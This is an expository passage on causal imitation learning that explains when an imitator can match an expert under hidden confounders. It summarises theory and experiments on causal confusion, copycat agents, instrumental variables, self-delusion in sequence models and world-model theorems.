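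The footage cannot show how much a policy earns, since it contains no rewards. Imitation instead relies on the assumption that the expert does well, and aims to match the expert. Zhang and colleagues call the expert's performance imitable, for a given causal graph and a given set of inputs to the policy, if the learner can compute from the observational distribution a policy π with

P(y | do(π)) = P(y)

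in every structural causal model that fits the graph. In other words, rewards must have the same distribution under the imitator as under the expert. A policy that manages this in most of the models does not count, because the learner cannot tell which model it is in.

### When copying is safe

Behaviour cloning works if the policy's inputs include every variable that directly influences the expert's action and no hidden confounder affects that action. The clone then chooses each action with the same probability as the expert would in the same situation, and the rest of the system is unchanged. Bareinboim and colleagues use the inverse propensity weighting formula to prove the same result for a sequence of decisions. For an exact clone, every correction factor in that formula is 1, so the clone's expected reward equals the expert's.

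These conditions are stricter than necessary. Zhang and colleagues replace them with the π-back-door criterion, which requires a set of variables that the imitator can observe and that blocks every back-door path from action to reward. If such a set Z exists, the imitator should copy P(x | z), the expert's action probabilities given that set alone. The action then carries no further information about the hidden influences on the reward, so seeing it and setting it have the same consequences:

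P(y | do(π)) = Σ P(y | x, z) P(x | z) P(z) = P(y)

The criterion is also necessary if the learner knows only the graph. Whenever no suitable set exists, there is a system that fits the graph in which no imitator can match the expert's results. The tail-light equations are one such system. Their graph contains the path X ← L → Y, which the imitator cannot block without seeing L. If we delete the arrow from L to Y, the light still affects the driver but no longer affects the result directly. Z then blocks every remaining back-door path, so copying P(x | z) matches the expert's results even though the imitator still cannot see the light.

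A learner can sometimes make up for a missing sense with other information. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) gives an example in which an expert driver responds to car horns, but the learner has cameras and no microphone. The horns depend only on the cars in front, behind and to the side. A learner that sees all three can work out when the driver would have heard a horn, and it matches the driver's reward of 1. Without the side camera, its reward is 0.5.

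Extra information can also make an imitator perform worse. Zhang and colleagues add a neighbouring car on the left to the highway example, and its driver also reacts to the tail light. The weather affects both the neighbour's braking and the reward, while the tail light has no direct effect on the reward. Suppose the light is on half the time and, independently, it rains half the time. The expert brakes when the light is on, the neighbour brakes when the light is on or it is raining, and braking in the rain causes a skid. The expert skids 25% of the time. An imitator that ignores the neighbour brakes at random half the time and also skids 25% of the time. An imitator that uses the neighbour's braking predicts the expert's actions more accurately, but when the neighbour brakes, it brakes two-thirds of the time. Since the neighbour always brakes in the rain, this imitator skids 33% of the time.

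Jamshidi, Akbari and Kiyavash (2023) prove in *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* that if any set of the imitator's inputs satisfies the criterion, so does the set of all inputs that directly or indirectly affect the action or the reward. Testing this one set is therefore enough to find out whether a suitable set exists. The neighbour's braking affects neither the action nor the reward, so it is not in this set.

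### Matching the expert and predicting an action's effect

One might expect that a learner able to predict the effects of its actions could always match the expert. Zhang and colleagues show that these are separate problems. In their example, U is a hidden fair coin and the learner has records of the other three variables, including the reward:

- X ← U
- W ← X
- Y ← U ⊕ ¬W

The expert's action always equals U, so the expert always earns 1. An imitator cannot see U, so it earns 0.5 whatever it does.

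The effect of X is nevertheless identifiable from the graph, through a method called front-door adjustment. It applies when an action affects the reward only through a recorded intermediate variable, here W, that the hidden confounder does not influence directly. The method first estimates how X changes W and then how W changes Y among cases with the same X:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_w P(w | x) Σ_x′ P(y | w, x′) P(x′)

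The formula requires records of every combination of X and W, but under these exact equations W always equals X, so some combinations never occur. Adding a little noise produces the missing combinations. If W differs from X one time in ten, the expert earns 0.9, every imitator still earns 0.5, and the formula correctly gives 0.5 for both actions. The learner can then predict exactly what its actions will achieve and can determine that it cannot match the expert.

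For the reverse case, suppose that X affects W, W affects Y, and there is no confounder. Nobody records Y, so the learner cannot compute the reward of any policy. But if it takes each action as often as the expert does, W will have the same distribution as it does under the expert, and so will the reward.

### Using the numbers in the data

If a graph fails the criterion, no guarantee can cover every system that fits the graph, but the recorded probabilities may exclude the systems where imitation fails. Zhang and colleagues use this idea when there is a surrogate, a recorded variable S that carries all of the action's influence on the unrecorded reward. If a policy gives S the same distribution as the expert does, the reward must match too.

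In one of their examples, slightly relabelled here, the reward depends only on S:

- X ← U₁ ⊕ U₂
- W ← X ⊕ U₃
- S ← W ⊕ U₂

The hidden variables are independent. U₁ and U₂ each equal 1 with probability 0.9, and U₃ equals 1 with probability 0.1. Under the expert, U₂ cancels out and S equals 1 in 82% of cases. Front-door adjustment shows that S equals 1 with probability 82% under do(X = 0) and 18% under do(X = 1). An imitator that always sets X to 0 therefore matches the expert's 82%, even though a hidden variable confounds X and S. An imitator that copies only how often the expert takes each action would get S = 1 in only 70% of cases.

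In general, the imitator has to solve an equation for the probability of choosing X = 1:

π(1) = [P(S = 1) − P(S = 1 | do(X = 0))] / [P(S = 1 | do(X = 1)) − P(S = 1 | do(X = 0))]

(The paper swaps the solutions for the two actions.) If U₁ equals 1 only 70% of the time, the expert's figure falls to 66%, and the equation gives π(1) = (0.66 − 0.82)/(0.18 − 0.82) = 0.25. The method fails if the solution is not between 0 and 1, or if both actions have the same effect and the expert does better than either, as with the noisy version of W above.

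### Several decisions in a row

With several decisions, it is not enough to check each one separately, because the imitator's early choices change the situations it faces later. Kumor and colleagues give an example with two hidden fair coins, U₁ and U₂:

- X₁ ← U₁
- Z ← U₁ ⊕ U₂
- X₂ ← Z
- Y ← ¬(X₁ ⊕ X₂ ⊕ U₂)

The expert always earns 1. The ordinary sequential back-door condition, under which a learner can predict a policy's effects, holds in this graph. But the imitator must choose X₁ without seeing U₁, and Z alone contains no information about U₂, so the imitator earns 0.5.

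The sequential π-back-door criterion works backwards from the last decision. At each decision, one redraws the graph so that all later actions depend on the imitator's chosen inputs instead of the expert's. Then either the inputs chosen for the current action must block every back-door path from that action to the reward, or the action must no longer affect the reward.

The second condition allows a later decision to make up for an earlier one. Suppose a senior doctor learns from a patient's history which of two drugs is suitable, prescribes it, and records it on the patient's chart. A test then reveals which drug is suitable, but the doctor chooses the second dose by repeating the drug on the chart. The patient recovers if the second dose is the suitable drug, whatever the first dose was. A trainee who has not heard the history can only guess the first drug. If the trainee then repeats the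 drug on the chart, as the doctor does, half the patients recover. If the trainee instead gives the second drug that the doctor's records pair with the test result, all of them recover, because the second dose no longer depends on the first guess.

Kumor and colleagues prove that the criterion is sufficient and necessary if the imitator may use everything it has observed before each action. They also give an efficient algorithm for finding suitable inputs. Necessity again means that when the criterion fails, the imitator cannot match the expert in at least one system that fits the graph. When Kumor and colleagues drew 10,000 random systems for each of several graphs, choosing the wrong inputs reduced the reward by less than 0.3% on average, compared with a loss of half the reward in the constructed examples.

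### Facts that hold only in some situations

Jamshidi, Akbari and Kiyavash study what an imitator gains from knowing that some arrows in the causal graph disappear in certain situations, which they call context-specific independence. In their example, a driver chooses a speed based on the speed limit, traffic and other conditions, but the demonstrations do not include the speed limit. The limit affects both the driver's speed and the reward, so the graph fails the criterion. In heavy traffic, however, the driver cannot reach the limit and ignores it, so an imitator can safely copy the driver there.

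To match the expert overall, the imitator needs a suitable set of inputs in every situation. Suppose the limit did not affect the reward in light traffic. The full graph would still show the path from speed to limit to reward, but one of its two arrows would be missing in each kind of traffic, so the expert would be imitable. Jamshidi and colleagues prove that checking each situation in this way gives the right answer if the variables that define the situations have no causes outside that group. The number of situations can double with each additional yes-or-no variable. The general problem is NP-hard, so an efficient method for all cases is unlikely. Still, in their tests on random graphs, knowing about three such variables made many more experts imitable.

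### Inferring the reward

A clone can be no better than its expert. Inverse reinforcement learning can do better because it uses the demonstrations to infer what the expert is trying to achieve, and then looks for a good policy for that goal. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat it as a game. The learner chooses a policy π, and an opponent chooses the reward function R, from a family the learner considers possible, that makes the policy look worst compared with the expert:

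ν* = min over π of max over R of (E[R] − E[R | do(π)])

If ν* is zero, the policy matches the expert under every reward function in the family. If it is negative, the policy beats the expert under all of them.

The example has a recorded traffic condition Z, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a reward of 1 if the action X differs from Z and 0 otherwise. The expert chooses at random and earns 0.5 on average. The learner does not know the reward function, only that it has the form αx + βz − γxz with 0 < α < γ. This implies that X = 1 is better than X = 0 when Z = 0 and worse when Z = 1, so the learner chooses the opposite of Z and always earns 1. The improvement comes entirely from the learner's assumption about the reward, since the expert's random choices contain no information about how to drive.

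Hidden confounders can mislead this method too. In a second version, the driver hears a car horn U₁, but the footage records neither the horn nor the wind U₂. The equations are Z ← U₁ ⊕ U₂, X ← U₁ and Y ← ¬X ⊕ Z ⊕ U₂, so the expert's reward Y is always 1. The learner sees an average reward of 1 for every recorded combination of X and Z and concludes that all policies are equally good, but any policy it chooses earns an average of 0.5.

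To avoid this, Ruan and colleagues first look for inputs that satisfy the sequential π-back-door criterion and then remove any that are unnecessary. An unnecessary input can be harmless to a clone, which responds to it exactly as the expert does. But if a hidden variable links that input to the reward, it may be impossible to predict from the data how a policy that responds differently will perform. Once the set is minimal, the learner can compute the expected reward of every policy that uses it under each candidate reward function. Solving the game then gives a policy at least as good as the expert's, and a better one if the learner knows enough about the reward.

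### The need for a causal graph

The main objection to using these criteria is that someone has to supply the causal graph. In the highway example, the graph has a few named variables. Nobody has drawn one for camera images with millions of pixels, or for a large collection of videos that may come from thousands of people whose reasons for acting are unknown.

Kumor and colleagues reply that the graph is "a fundamental requirement", since any agent that faces hidden variables has to encode the necessary knowledge somehow. Plain behaviour cloning also depends on the causal assumption that the recordings contain whatever the expert reacted to. The recordings alone can't show whether this assumption holds. In the tail-light footage, X and Z look like two independent coin flips, and they would look the same if the driver ignored the light and accelerated at random. Cloning is safe if the driver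 ignored the light, but not if the driver reacted to it.

*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) uses a rougher graph for tasks with a thousand or more steps, where checking the full sequential criterion takes too much computation. It applies the criterion to a short window of recent steps, assuming that influences do not last long and that the causal structure is the same at every step. In one task, a simulated four-legged robot has to cross a maze. The expert knows which way the robot is facing, but the imitator has only a compass, which the wind disturbs. The wind also affects the robot's chance of reaching the goal. An imitator that uses the compass may learn to turn right when it points east, and then turn into walls when the wind changes. The criterion excludes the compass, but it does not guarantee that the imitator will match the expert, because the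 imitator still cannot observe the robot's orientation. The researchers also had the graph only because they had built the simulation.

A learner can also assume the standard structure of states, actions and rewards, as in *Causal Imitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The paper distinguishes cases only by whether hidden variables link the action to the reward, to the next state or to both. If they affect only one of the two, the learner can put bounds on it and search for a policy that does at least as well as the expert in the worst case, though this does not always succeed. When the reward is confounded, the imitator cannot close the gap in a one-step problem, but over many steps it may compensate by reaching better states than the expert did.

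Other methods replace the graph with different assumptions. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) distinguishes variables that only the expert sees from noise that neither the expert nor the imitator sees. It uses earlier parts of each recording as instrumental variables to remove the effect of the noise. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) gives conditions under which noisy measurements can serve as proxies for the true state.

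These replies show that an imitator can often succeed without a detailed graph, but it still needs some knowledge from outside the recordings about which hidden influences on the expert also affect the result. Engineers may have that knowledge for a simulator or a well-understood machine, but they would mostly be guessing for a large collection of internet videos.

### Why more demonstrations do not help

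Imitability is defined in terms of the observational distribution, which a learner would know exactly only after infinitely many demonstrations. Collecting more data therefore cannot make a non-imitable expert imitable. Ruan and colleagues prove a stronger result for the template in which hidden variables affect both rewards and next states. For any observational distribution that gives every combination of events positive probability, some environment produces exactly that distribution, and every imitator in it does worse than the expert from every state.

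The one-step case follows from the lower bound in the clinic example, which counts an action as a failure whenever the expert chose another. If the expert takes each of two actions half the time and succeeds in 90% of cases after either one, the lower bound on each action's success rate is 0.5 × 0.9 = 45%. An imitator without the expert's information succeeds only 45% of the time in the worst environment that fits the demonstrations.

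A world model trained on such demonstrations makes the same error as in the shop example. Even if the highway footage included the reward, the model would predict success after either action, when each succeeds only half the time, and more footage of the same kind would not correct it. Trying both actions would correct the prediction but would not help the planner choose, because it still could not observe the light. To match the driver, the planner needs a camera that shows the light, or other sensors from which it can infer whether the light is on.

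## Experiments on imitation from misleading demonstrations

In the tail-light example, the imitator fails because it lacks a sensor. In experiments, imitators have also failed when they had every sensor they needed. There are three different failures here, and they can occur together:

- The recordings lack something the expert reacted to, such as the tail light.
- The recordings include something that accompanies the expert's action without causing it, such as a lamp that comes on when the driver brakes.
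- The imitator can work out what it did a moment ago, and repeats it.

### A lamp on the dashboard

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give the example of two driving programs that learn from the same recordings. One sees the road and the dashboard, where a lamp lights up whenever the driver brakes. The other sees only the road. A driver who is braking in one frame is usually still braking in the next, so the lamp predicts the driver's action very well. The program that sees the lamp learns to brake only when it is on, and so never starts to brake for a pedestrian. The program with less information drives well.

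The experiments tested this on two control tasks (driving a weak car up a hill and making a one-legged robot hop) and three Atari games. Some imitators also received the expert's previous action, which in the games appeared as a number in a corner of the screen. All the imitators predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on held-out recordings, but those given the previous action earned less reward when they acted for themselves, and they needed many more demonstrations to catch up or never did. In Pong, the imitator that saw the number predicted the expert's actions better than the one that didn't, but played worse.

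de Haan and colleagues also reproduce results from an earlier driving experiment by Wang and colleagues, set in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. Two imitators had the same network, but only one saw where its car had recently been:

| | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.9 | 269.0 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
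| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

Their remedy is to search for the inputs that caused the expert's actions. A single network learns to imitate the expert from any of the 2ⁿ subsets of n inputs. The learner then tries different subsets in the environment and keeps the one that seems to earn the most reward. In the two control tasks, the search took tens of episodes and correctly excluded the previous action. For the games, the researchers first had to compress each image into 30 or 50 numbers, and the method then removed the harm in two of the three. A second version asks the expert for advice instead of using rewards, so it also needs information that the recordings do not contain. It worked in the control tasks but not in the games.

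### Copying the last action

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, point out that an imitator can often infer the previous action from two successive camera frames, even if it isn't printed on the screen. They call the resulting failure the copycat problem. Suppose a recording shows a car that waits at a red light for 50 frames and then drives for 50. A program that repeats the driver's last action is right in every frame except the one where the light turns green, so it scores about 99%, but on the road it would never start moving again after stopping.

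Wen and colleagues studied six simulated robot tasks in which the imitator sees the positions of the robot's joints but not their speeds. Two frames are enough to estimate the speeds, but they also reveal the last action. To detect whether the imitator was copying earlier actions, the researchers trained a separate network to predict each action from the nine before it. The imitator's actions were easier to predict than the expert's in all six tasks, and in the hopping task the prediction error was about an eighth of the expert's. One walking robot fell over because its right knee kept repeating the same movement, and some running robots never started to move.

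The method trains two networks against each other. An encoder summarizes the frames, and the imitator chooses its action from that summary. An opponent is trained to predict the previous action from the same summary, while the encoder is trained to prevent this. The opponent also receives the current action, so this training does not push the encoder to discard information that the two actions share. A separate penalty limits how much information the summary can hold.

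| Task | Reward with one frame | With two frames | Two frames and the remedy | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,300 | 1,750 | 2,150 | 2,348 |
| Half-Cheetah | −38 | 820 | 1,250 | 1,336 |
| Walker | 363 | 592 | 1,296 | 2,428 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 4,963 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −54 | −10 |

Unlike in the driving experiment, seeing the past helped in five of the six tasks even before the remedy was applied, so history can be both useful and misleading. The Hopper task also shows that prediction error is a poor guide to performance. The remedy without its information penalty made the imitator's error on held-out recordings more than ten times as large, yet the imitator's reward rose from 293 to 683. Wen and colleagues report no significant improvement yet with camera images as input.

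The experiments also tested DAgger, an older method that lets the imitator act, asks the expert what it would have done in the situations that arise, and trains on the answers. With 1,000 questions, DAgger scored 2,170 on the Walker task, well above the remedy's 1,296, but it needs an expert who is available to answer.

Ordinary driving tests can miss copying, because a car's next few seconds mostly follow from its last one. Zhou, Shi and Li (2025), in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, therefore built a test from real traffic recorded by the self-driving company Waymo. For the same second of driving history, it sets several destinations, which the car can reach by going straight, turning or changing lanes. A planner that simply continues its past motion cannot reach them all. (World models can also learn to reproduce recorded behaviour instead of responding to the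 action they are given.)

### Causal confusion or covariate shift

de Haan and colleagues call the dashboard failure causal confusion, because the program mistakes an effect of braking for its cause. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) explains such failures by feedback. An imitator's actions influence what it sees next, so one mistake can lead to situations that were rare in the recordings. This is a form of covariate shift, in which the inputs occur with different frequencies after training but the right response to each stays the same.

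The dashboard example fits this account. The recordings contain frames with a pedestrian ahead and the lamp still off, in which the driver starts to brake. A program that learned these frames correctly would drive safely. They are rare in the recordings, but a program that has failed to brake encounters only frames like these. More demonstrations would help, as they did in some of de Haan and colleagues' tasks, and so would giving the rare frames more weight. Spencer and colleagues propose corrections of this kind for problems of moderate difficulty. They assume that the relevant situations are not too rare in the recordings and that the learner can recover from an error in one step, which they acknowledge is often a very strong requirement.

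But covariate shift cannot explain every case. Tagor and colleagues construct an example with a single decision, so the imitator's actions cannot affect what it sees. A robot must choose between two routes. The sheltered route succeeds 75% of the time, and the exposed route always succeeds in calm weather and always fails in wind. During the demonstrations the wind blows a quarter of the time, so the routes are equally good, and the expert takes whichever one it is facing, which is the sheltered route two-thirds of the time. The imitator cannot tell which way it is facing but has a compass, which the wind reverses.

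In the demonstrations, following the compass is the best way to predict the expert. When it points to the exposed route, the expert takes that route 60% of the time, and when it points to the sheltered one, the expert takes that one 86% of the time. Later the wind becomes more common:

| Policy | Success when wind blows 25% of the time | Success when wind blows 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 75% | 58% |
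| Ignore the compass and take the sheltered route two times in three | 75% | 58% |
| Follow the compass | 69% | 40% |

Tagor and colleagues prove that reweighting the demonstrations cannot fix this. Whatever the compass reads, the best prediction is that the expert follows it, and reweighting the readings doesn't change that. The underlying problem is that the relationship between the compass and the expert's action has changed. In the windier conditions, an expert whose compass pointed to the exposed route would take it only one time in seven. In the dashboard lamp example, however, the driver's response to each combination of pedestrian and lamp stays the same. The two explanations therefore apply to different cases, and extra data or reweighting can help only where the expert's response to the imitator's inputs is stable.

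### A shortcut built into the training target

In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (November 2026), Guo, Dong and colleagues describe a shortcut that they argue more data cannot remove. A robot runs a large trained base model with fixed weights, and a human operator takes over by remote control when the robot is about to fail. From these takeovers, a small network learns a correction Δ to add to the base model's action. Its training target is a_h − a_b, the operator's action minus the base model's.

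It seems natural to tell the small network what the base model was going to do. But its error can be rearranged:

Δ − (a_h − a_b) = (a_b + Δ) − a_h

The right side is the error of a policy that imitates the operator directly, with a_b + Δ as its action. If the network receives a_b as an input, it can cancel the base model's action by including −a_b in its output Δ. Learning the correction is then the same problem as learning the operator's whole behaviour from scratch, however many takeovers there are. A small network trained on a few takeovers cannot do that well. Guo and colleagues therefore withhold a_b and give the network only the size of the base model's intended step.

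They tested this on a simulated task in which a robot places a soft pad on a target. The base model succeeded 57.5% of the time. The correction raised success to 95.0%, but success fell to 40.0% when the network also received the base action. That version still scored higher than the base model on how well the pad covered the target, 50.9% to 39.3%. On a real robot that inserts plugs into sockets, two hours of takeovers raised success from 10.0% to 53.3% over 30 attempts. Retraining the base model on the same two hours gave 20.0%.

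The proof is correct, but more data could still help. With enough takeovers, imitating the operator from scratch would also produce a good policy, although the network would still have no reason to build on the base model. The proof also covers only errors in the predicted action, while the network used in the experiments was trained with an extra penalty for large corrections. Withholding the base action does not entirely remove the shortcut. The base model computes its action from the camera images, the robot's state and an instruction. The small network sees the images and the state, so it could in principle reconstruct much of that action, but this is apparently too hard for it to learn in practice.

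### Mazes with a hidden wind

Tagor and colleagues' July 2026 experiments, which include the maze with the wind-disturbed compass, combine several of these difficulties. The four-legged robot has up to 1,000 steps to cross the maze. In a harder version, a humanoid robot has up to 2,000 steps. Its imitator cannot observe the speed of the body's centre of mass and instead has a vibration sensor, which earth tremors disturb. In both versions, the distribution of the disturbance differs between the demonstrations and the final test.

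The researchers choose the imitator's inputs by applying Kumor and colleagues' sequential π-back-door criterion to a short window of steps, ten for the four-legged robot and two for the humanoid. The calculation takes seconds, compared with over four hours for all 2,000 steps. They prove that repeating the window's pattern of inputs satisfies the criterion for the whole episode, assuming that influences are short-lived and the causal structure repeats.

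The window can be too short or too long. In one example, every arrow and hidden link spans a single step, but several hidden links in a row connect the last action to the reward through an action two steps earlier. A one-step window misses this connection. Very long windows also performed badly in the experiments, because they gave the learner too many inputs.

They tested four imitation algorithms, each with the permitted inputs ("causal") and with every sensor:

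- Behaviour cloning (BC) never practises in the maze.
- Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a second network to distinguish the imitator from the expert, and rewards the imitator when the two look alike.
- Soft Q imitation learning (SQIL) gives every recorded expert step a reward of 1 and every step of its own a reward of 0, then applies ordinary reinforcement learning. This encourages it to return to situations the expert has been in.
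- Inverse soft-Q learning (IQ-Learn) learns action values Q directly from the expert's behaviour. The implied reward for action x with inputs z is Q(z, x) − γV(z′), where V(z′) is the value of the next situation.

Causal SQIL and Causal IQ-Learn are new. The causal versions differ from the ordinary ones only in their inputs. These were the success rates in the final test, in per cent:

| Maze | Expert | Causal BC | Causal GAIL | Causal SQIL | Causal IQ-Learn | Best ordinary version |
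|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged, medium | 87.6 | 77.9 | 74.1 | 90.7 | 84.3 | 0.0 |
| Four-legged, large | 55.9 | 39.8 | 7.3 | 45.0 | 58.9 | 0.0 |
| Humanoid, medium | 33.8 | 10.4 | 0.0 | 24.7 | 19.1 | 5.4 |
| Humanoid, large | 7.0 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 8.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |

The ordinary versions almost always failed. Choosing the right inputs was not enough, because small errors accumulate over a long task. Causal behaviour cloning reached 88.9% of the expert's performance in the medium maze, but only 71.2% in the large maze and 30.8% in the medium humanoid maze. In the large maze, it followed the expert's path at first, then drifted into places the demonstrations did not cover and could not get back. This covariate shift occurred even though the learner ignored the misleading compass.

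Tagor and colleagues report that their two new methods achieve 90% of the expert's success rate on average. The totals over all four mazes match that figure, but the percentages for individual mazes range from 43% to 114%. The large humanoid maze provides little evidence, since the expert succeeded only 7% of the time and each imitator had only 100 test runs.

The confounder alone was not enough to make the ordinary versions fail. During training, when the wind was distributed as in the demonstrations, they did about as well as the causal ones, and sometimes slightly better because the compass was useful. They collapsed when the wind changed. The size of the disturbance also mattered. In the medium maze, at 15% of full strength, ordinary GAIL, SQIL and IQ-Learn each succeeded about 80% of the time, and GAIL did slightly better than its causal version. At 50%, GAIL succeeded 40% of the time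 and the other two never did.

In the large maze, causal methods had a clear advantage even at 15% strength, with a best success rate of 51.8% against 21.2% for ordinary methods. Some of this advantage may come from the extra history they used. As the paper describes them, the causal versions took the last ten steps as input and the ordinary ones only the current step, and the causal versions did worse without that history. Giving the ordinary versions the same history would have made the comparison cleaner.

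The results show that knowing which sensor to ignore can help a great deal. But the researchers designed the disturbance and supplied the causal graph, so the results don't show that a learner could have identified that sensor itself. Tagor and colleagues acknowledge that an error in the graph, such as a missing arrow, could make the learned policy worse.

### Past behaviour as an instrument

Instrumental variables offer a way to deal with hidden confounders without measuring them. An instrument is a recorded variable that influences the action, has no connection with the confounder, and affects the outcome only through the action. Take the harmful drug that a doctor gives mainly to rich patients. Suppose a coin flip decides which patients receive a letter recommending it, and the letter raises the share who take the drug from 30% to 70%. Recovery falls from 57% to 53%. The letter changed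 treatment for 40% of patients and recovery by −4 percentage points, so the drug's effect is −4/0.4, or −10 points. This is the true figure, and nobody had to record wealth. (The calculation relies on the drug having the same effect on everyone.)

Shao and colleagues apply this idea to imitation in a method called DML-IL. In their example, an airline's experts set ticket prices using knowledge of seasonal demand that the recordings lack. Unpredictable operating costs, which the experts do not know either, also change the final price. A recorded action is therefore

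a_t = π_E(s_t, u_t) + e_t

where π_E is the expert's policy, s_t the recorded state, u_t what only the expert sees, and e_t the noise that neither sees. The noise also affects the recorded states, so a clone that predicts prices from the recordings learns to reproduce the noise as if it were part of the expert's policy.

Shao and colleagues assume that noise from k or more steps ago is unrelated to the current noise. The recorded history up to that point, h_{t−k}, can then serve as an instrument, because it helps to predict the present situation but not the present noise. Averaged over everything that could follow the older history, the noise is zero, and the learner can look for a policy π_h that satisfies

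E[a_t | h_{t−k}] = E[π_h(h_t) | h_{t−k}]

Given only the older history, the policy's average action must equal the average recorded action. The algorithm first learns a model that generates the next k steps from an older history. It then trains the policy on these generated continuations instead of the recorded ones, whose noise is correlated with the recorded action. Because the policy reads the whole history, it can also partly infer what the expert saw, such as the season.

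The experiments tested DML-IL on simulated ticket pricing and on three simulated robots with a changing target speed that only the expert could see. Each learner had 40 recordings of 500 steps each. DML-IL earned the most reward of the imitators tested in all four tasks. Behaviour cloning did little better than random in ticket pricing, even when it had access to the history. A method that removed the noise but did not infer what the expert saw scored between behaviour cloning and DML-IL. DML-IL's advantage shrank as the noise lasted longer, because older history is less informative about the present. When the noise lasted 20 steps, DML-IL's reward in ticket pricing was close to that of the method that only removed the noise.

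The method works only if the noise is added to the action and the user knows roughly how long the noise lasts. Shao and colleagues say that this duration generally cannot be confirmed from the data, and that the method does not suit much of healthcare, where confounding is rarely additive. Their guarantee also depends on how much the expert's history reveals about what the expert saw, and the imitator's history may reveal less once the imitator starts to act.

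### Treating one's own actions as evidence

Suppose a machine has two levers, one that pays out 60% of the time and one that pays out 40%. An expert is recorded playing it many times. The better lever varies between recordings, but the expert always knows which it is and pulls only that one. A sequence model, which learns to predict each item in a recording from those before it, soon learns that the first pull reveals the better lever and that every later pull repeats the first.

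When the model acts on its own, it starts with no information about which lever is better, so it picks one at random. That pull then becomes part of its history. In the recordings, a pull was always a sign that the lever was good, so the model keeps pulling the same lever regardless of the payouts. It wins 50% of the time on average, compared with the expert's 60%.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this a delusion, in which "the agent mistakes its own actions for evidence about the task". Here, the imitator copies itself because a variable is missing. The solution is to treat the model's own actions as interventions. When the model pulls a lever at random, only the result is evidence about which lever is better. After one win, the chance that it pulled the better lever rises from 50% to 60%, and after one loss it falls to 40%. With enough pulls, the model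 can identify the better lever and approach the expert's success rate.

A model can learn this during training if it chooses actions itself and the expert says what it would have done at each point. In the lever example, the expert always names the better lever, whichever one the model pulled, so only the payouts, not the model's own pulls, help predict the expert's answer. Ortega and colleagues add that delusions arise only when there is a hidden confounder, and that many practical domains may not be much affected.

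Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, prove a more general result for cases where the history gradually reveals what the expert knew. Imitators that practise during training learn to recover from their early mistakes. Those that learn only from recordings of the expert treat their own mistakes as if the expert had made them, and often "latch" onto an action and repeat it. The result holds whether or not an expert is available to answer questions.

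The results of Tagor and colleagues are consistent with this. In the medium maze with the disturbance at 85% of full strength, ordinary GAIL, which learns from its own current behaviour, succeeded 38% of the time, while the other ordinary methods never did. But GAIL may also have had more practice, so the comparison is not conclusive. Practice cannot make up for a hidden variable that cannot be inferred from the history, such as the tail light.

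### Learning to experiment by watching

Despite these failures, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) show in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that an agent trained only on recordings can learn to find out about causes for itself, provided it can interact with its environment after training. It can learn from the recordings a general strategy of experimenting first and then using what it has found. In their experiments, agents trained to imitate an expert that experimented could discover and use causal links that had never appeared in their training data.

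The lever machine shows why this does not contradict the earlier results. Suppose the expert does not know which lever is better, tries both many times and then settles on the one that pays more. Every choice depends only on earlier pulls and payouts, which are all in the recording. No hidden variable influences the expert's actions directly, so behaviour cloning works, and the clone will test the levers of a new machine in the same way. Recordings of an expert who already knew which lever was better would never show this strategy.

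Lampinen and colleagues found that written explanations in the training data helped agents learn experimental strategies in more complex environments. They also found that language models could apply an experimental strategy after seeing a few examples with explanations, although the models' basic training is only to predict text. The researchers do not claim that passive learning is as good as active learning, or that it solves confounding. Their environments rely on simplifying assumptions, and it is an open question whether agents could learn the same strategies in practice without them. The researchers expect models with some active training to develop more robust causal strategies than purely passive ones.

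## Theorems that derive a world model from an agent's competence

The proofs so far show what an agent could learn from data. Several recent theorems instead start from an agent that already acts well in many situations and show what it must have learned, whatever its architecture or training.

Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that the older good regulator theorem (Conant and Ashby, 1970) proves only that some optimal controller responds to each state in a fixed way. That response could be the same in every state, as with a heater that never switches off in a climate that is always cold. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it, although it has a reputation for doing so.

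### Adapting to known changes in the environment

Richens and Everitt's theorem concerns an agent that makes one decision and receives a reward that depends on the decision and the environment. Someone then changes the environment, for instance by fixing a variable at one value, adding a constant to it or hiding it from the agent. The agent knows what has changed but gets no chance to practise. In one of their examples, a doctor moves to a new ward where the patients have had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. The doctor knows about the treatment and has to make good decisions straight away.

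Suppose the agent makes the best decision after every change of this kind, and also when a change happens only with some known probability. Anyone who knows the reward function can then work out, from the agent's decisions, the causal graph over all the variables that influence the reward, and all the probabilities that go with it. The graph includes variables that the agent never observes. The proof relies on four assumptions:

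- The decision affects the reward directly, but it does not affect any environment variable that the reward depends on. Labelling an image meets this condition, and steering a robot does not.
- No single policy is best whatever the probabilities in the environment. Otherwise the agent could do well without knowing anything about them.
- The environment is not one of a set of finely tuned exceptions, which have measure zero. In one exception, a variable changes how widely another one varies but never changes the average reward, so it leaves no trace in the agent's decisions.
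- The list of environment variables includes every common cause of two others. The agent need not observe these causes, but it has to cope with changes to them.

The last assumption is hard to meet when there is hidden confounding. In the example of the drug that a doctor gives mainly to rich patients, wealth would have to be on the list, and the agent would have to make good decisions however the share of rich patients changed.

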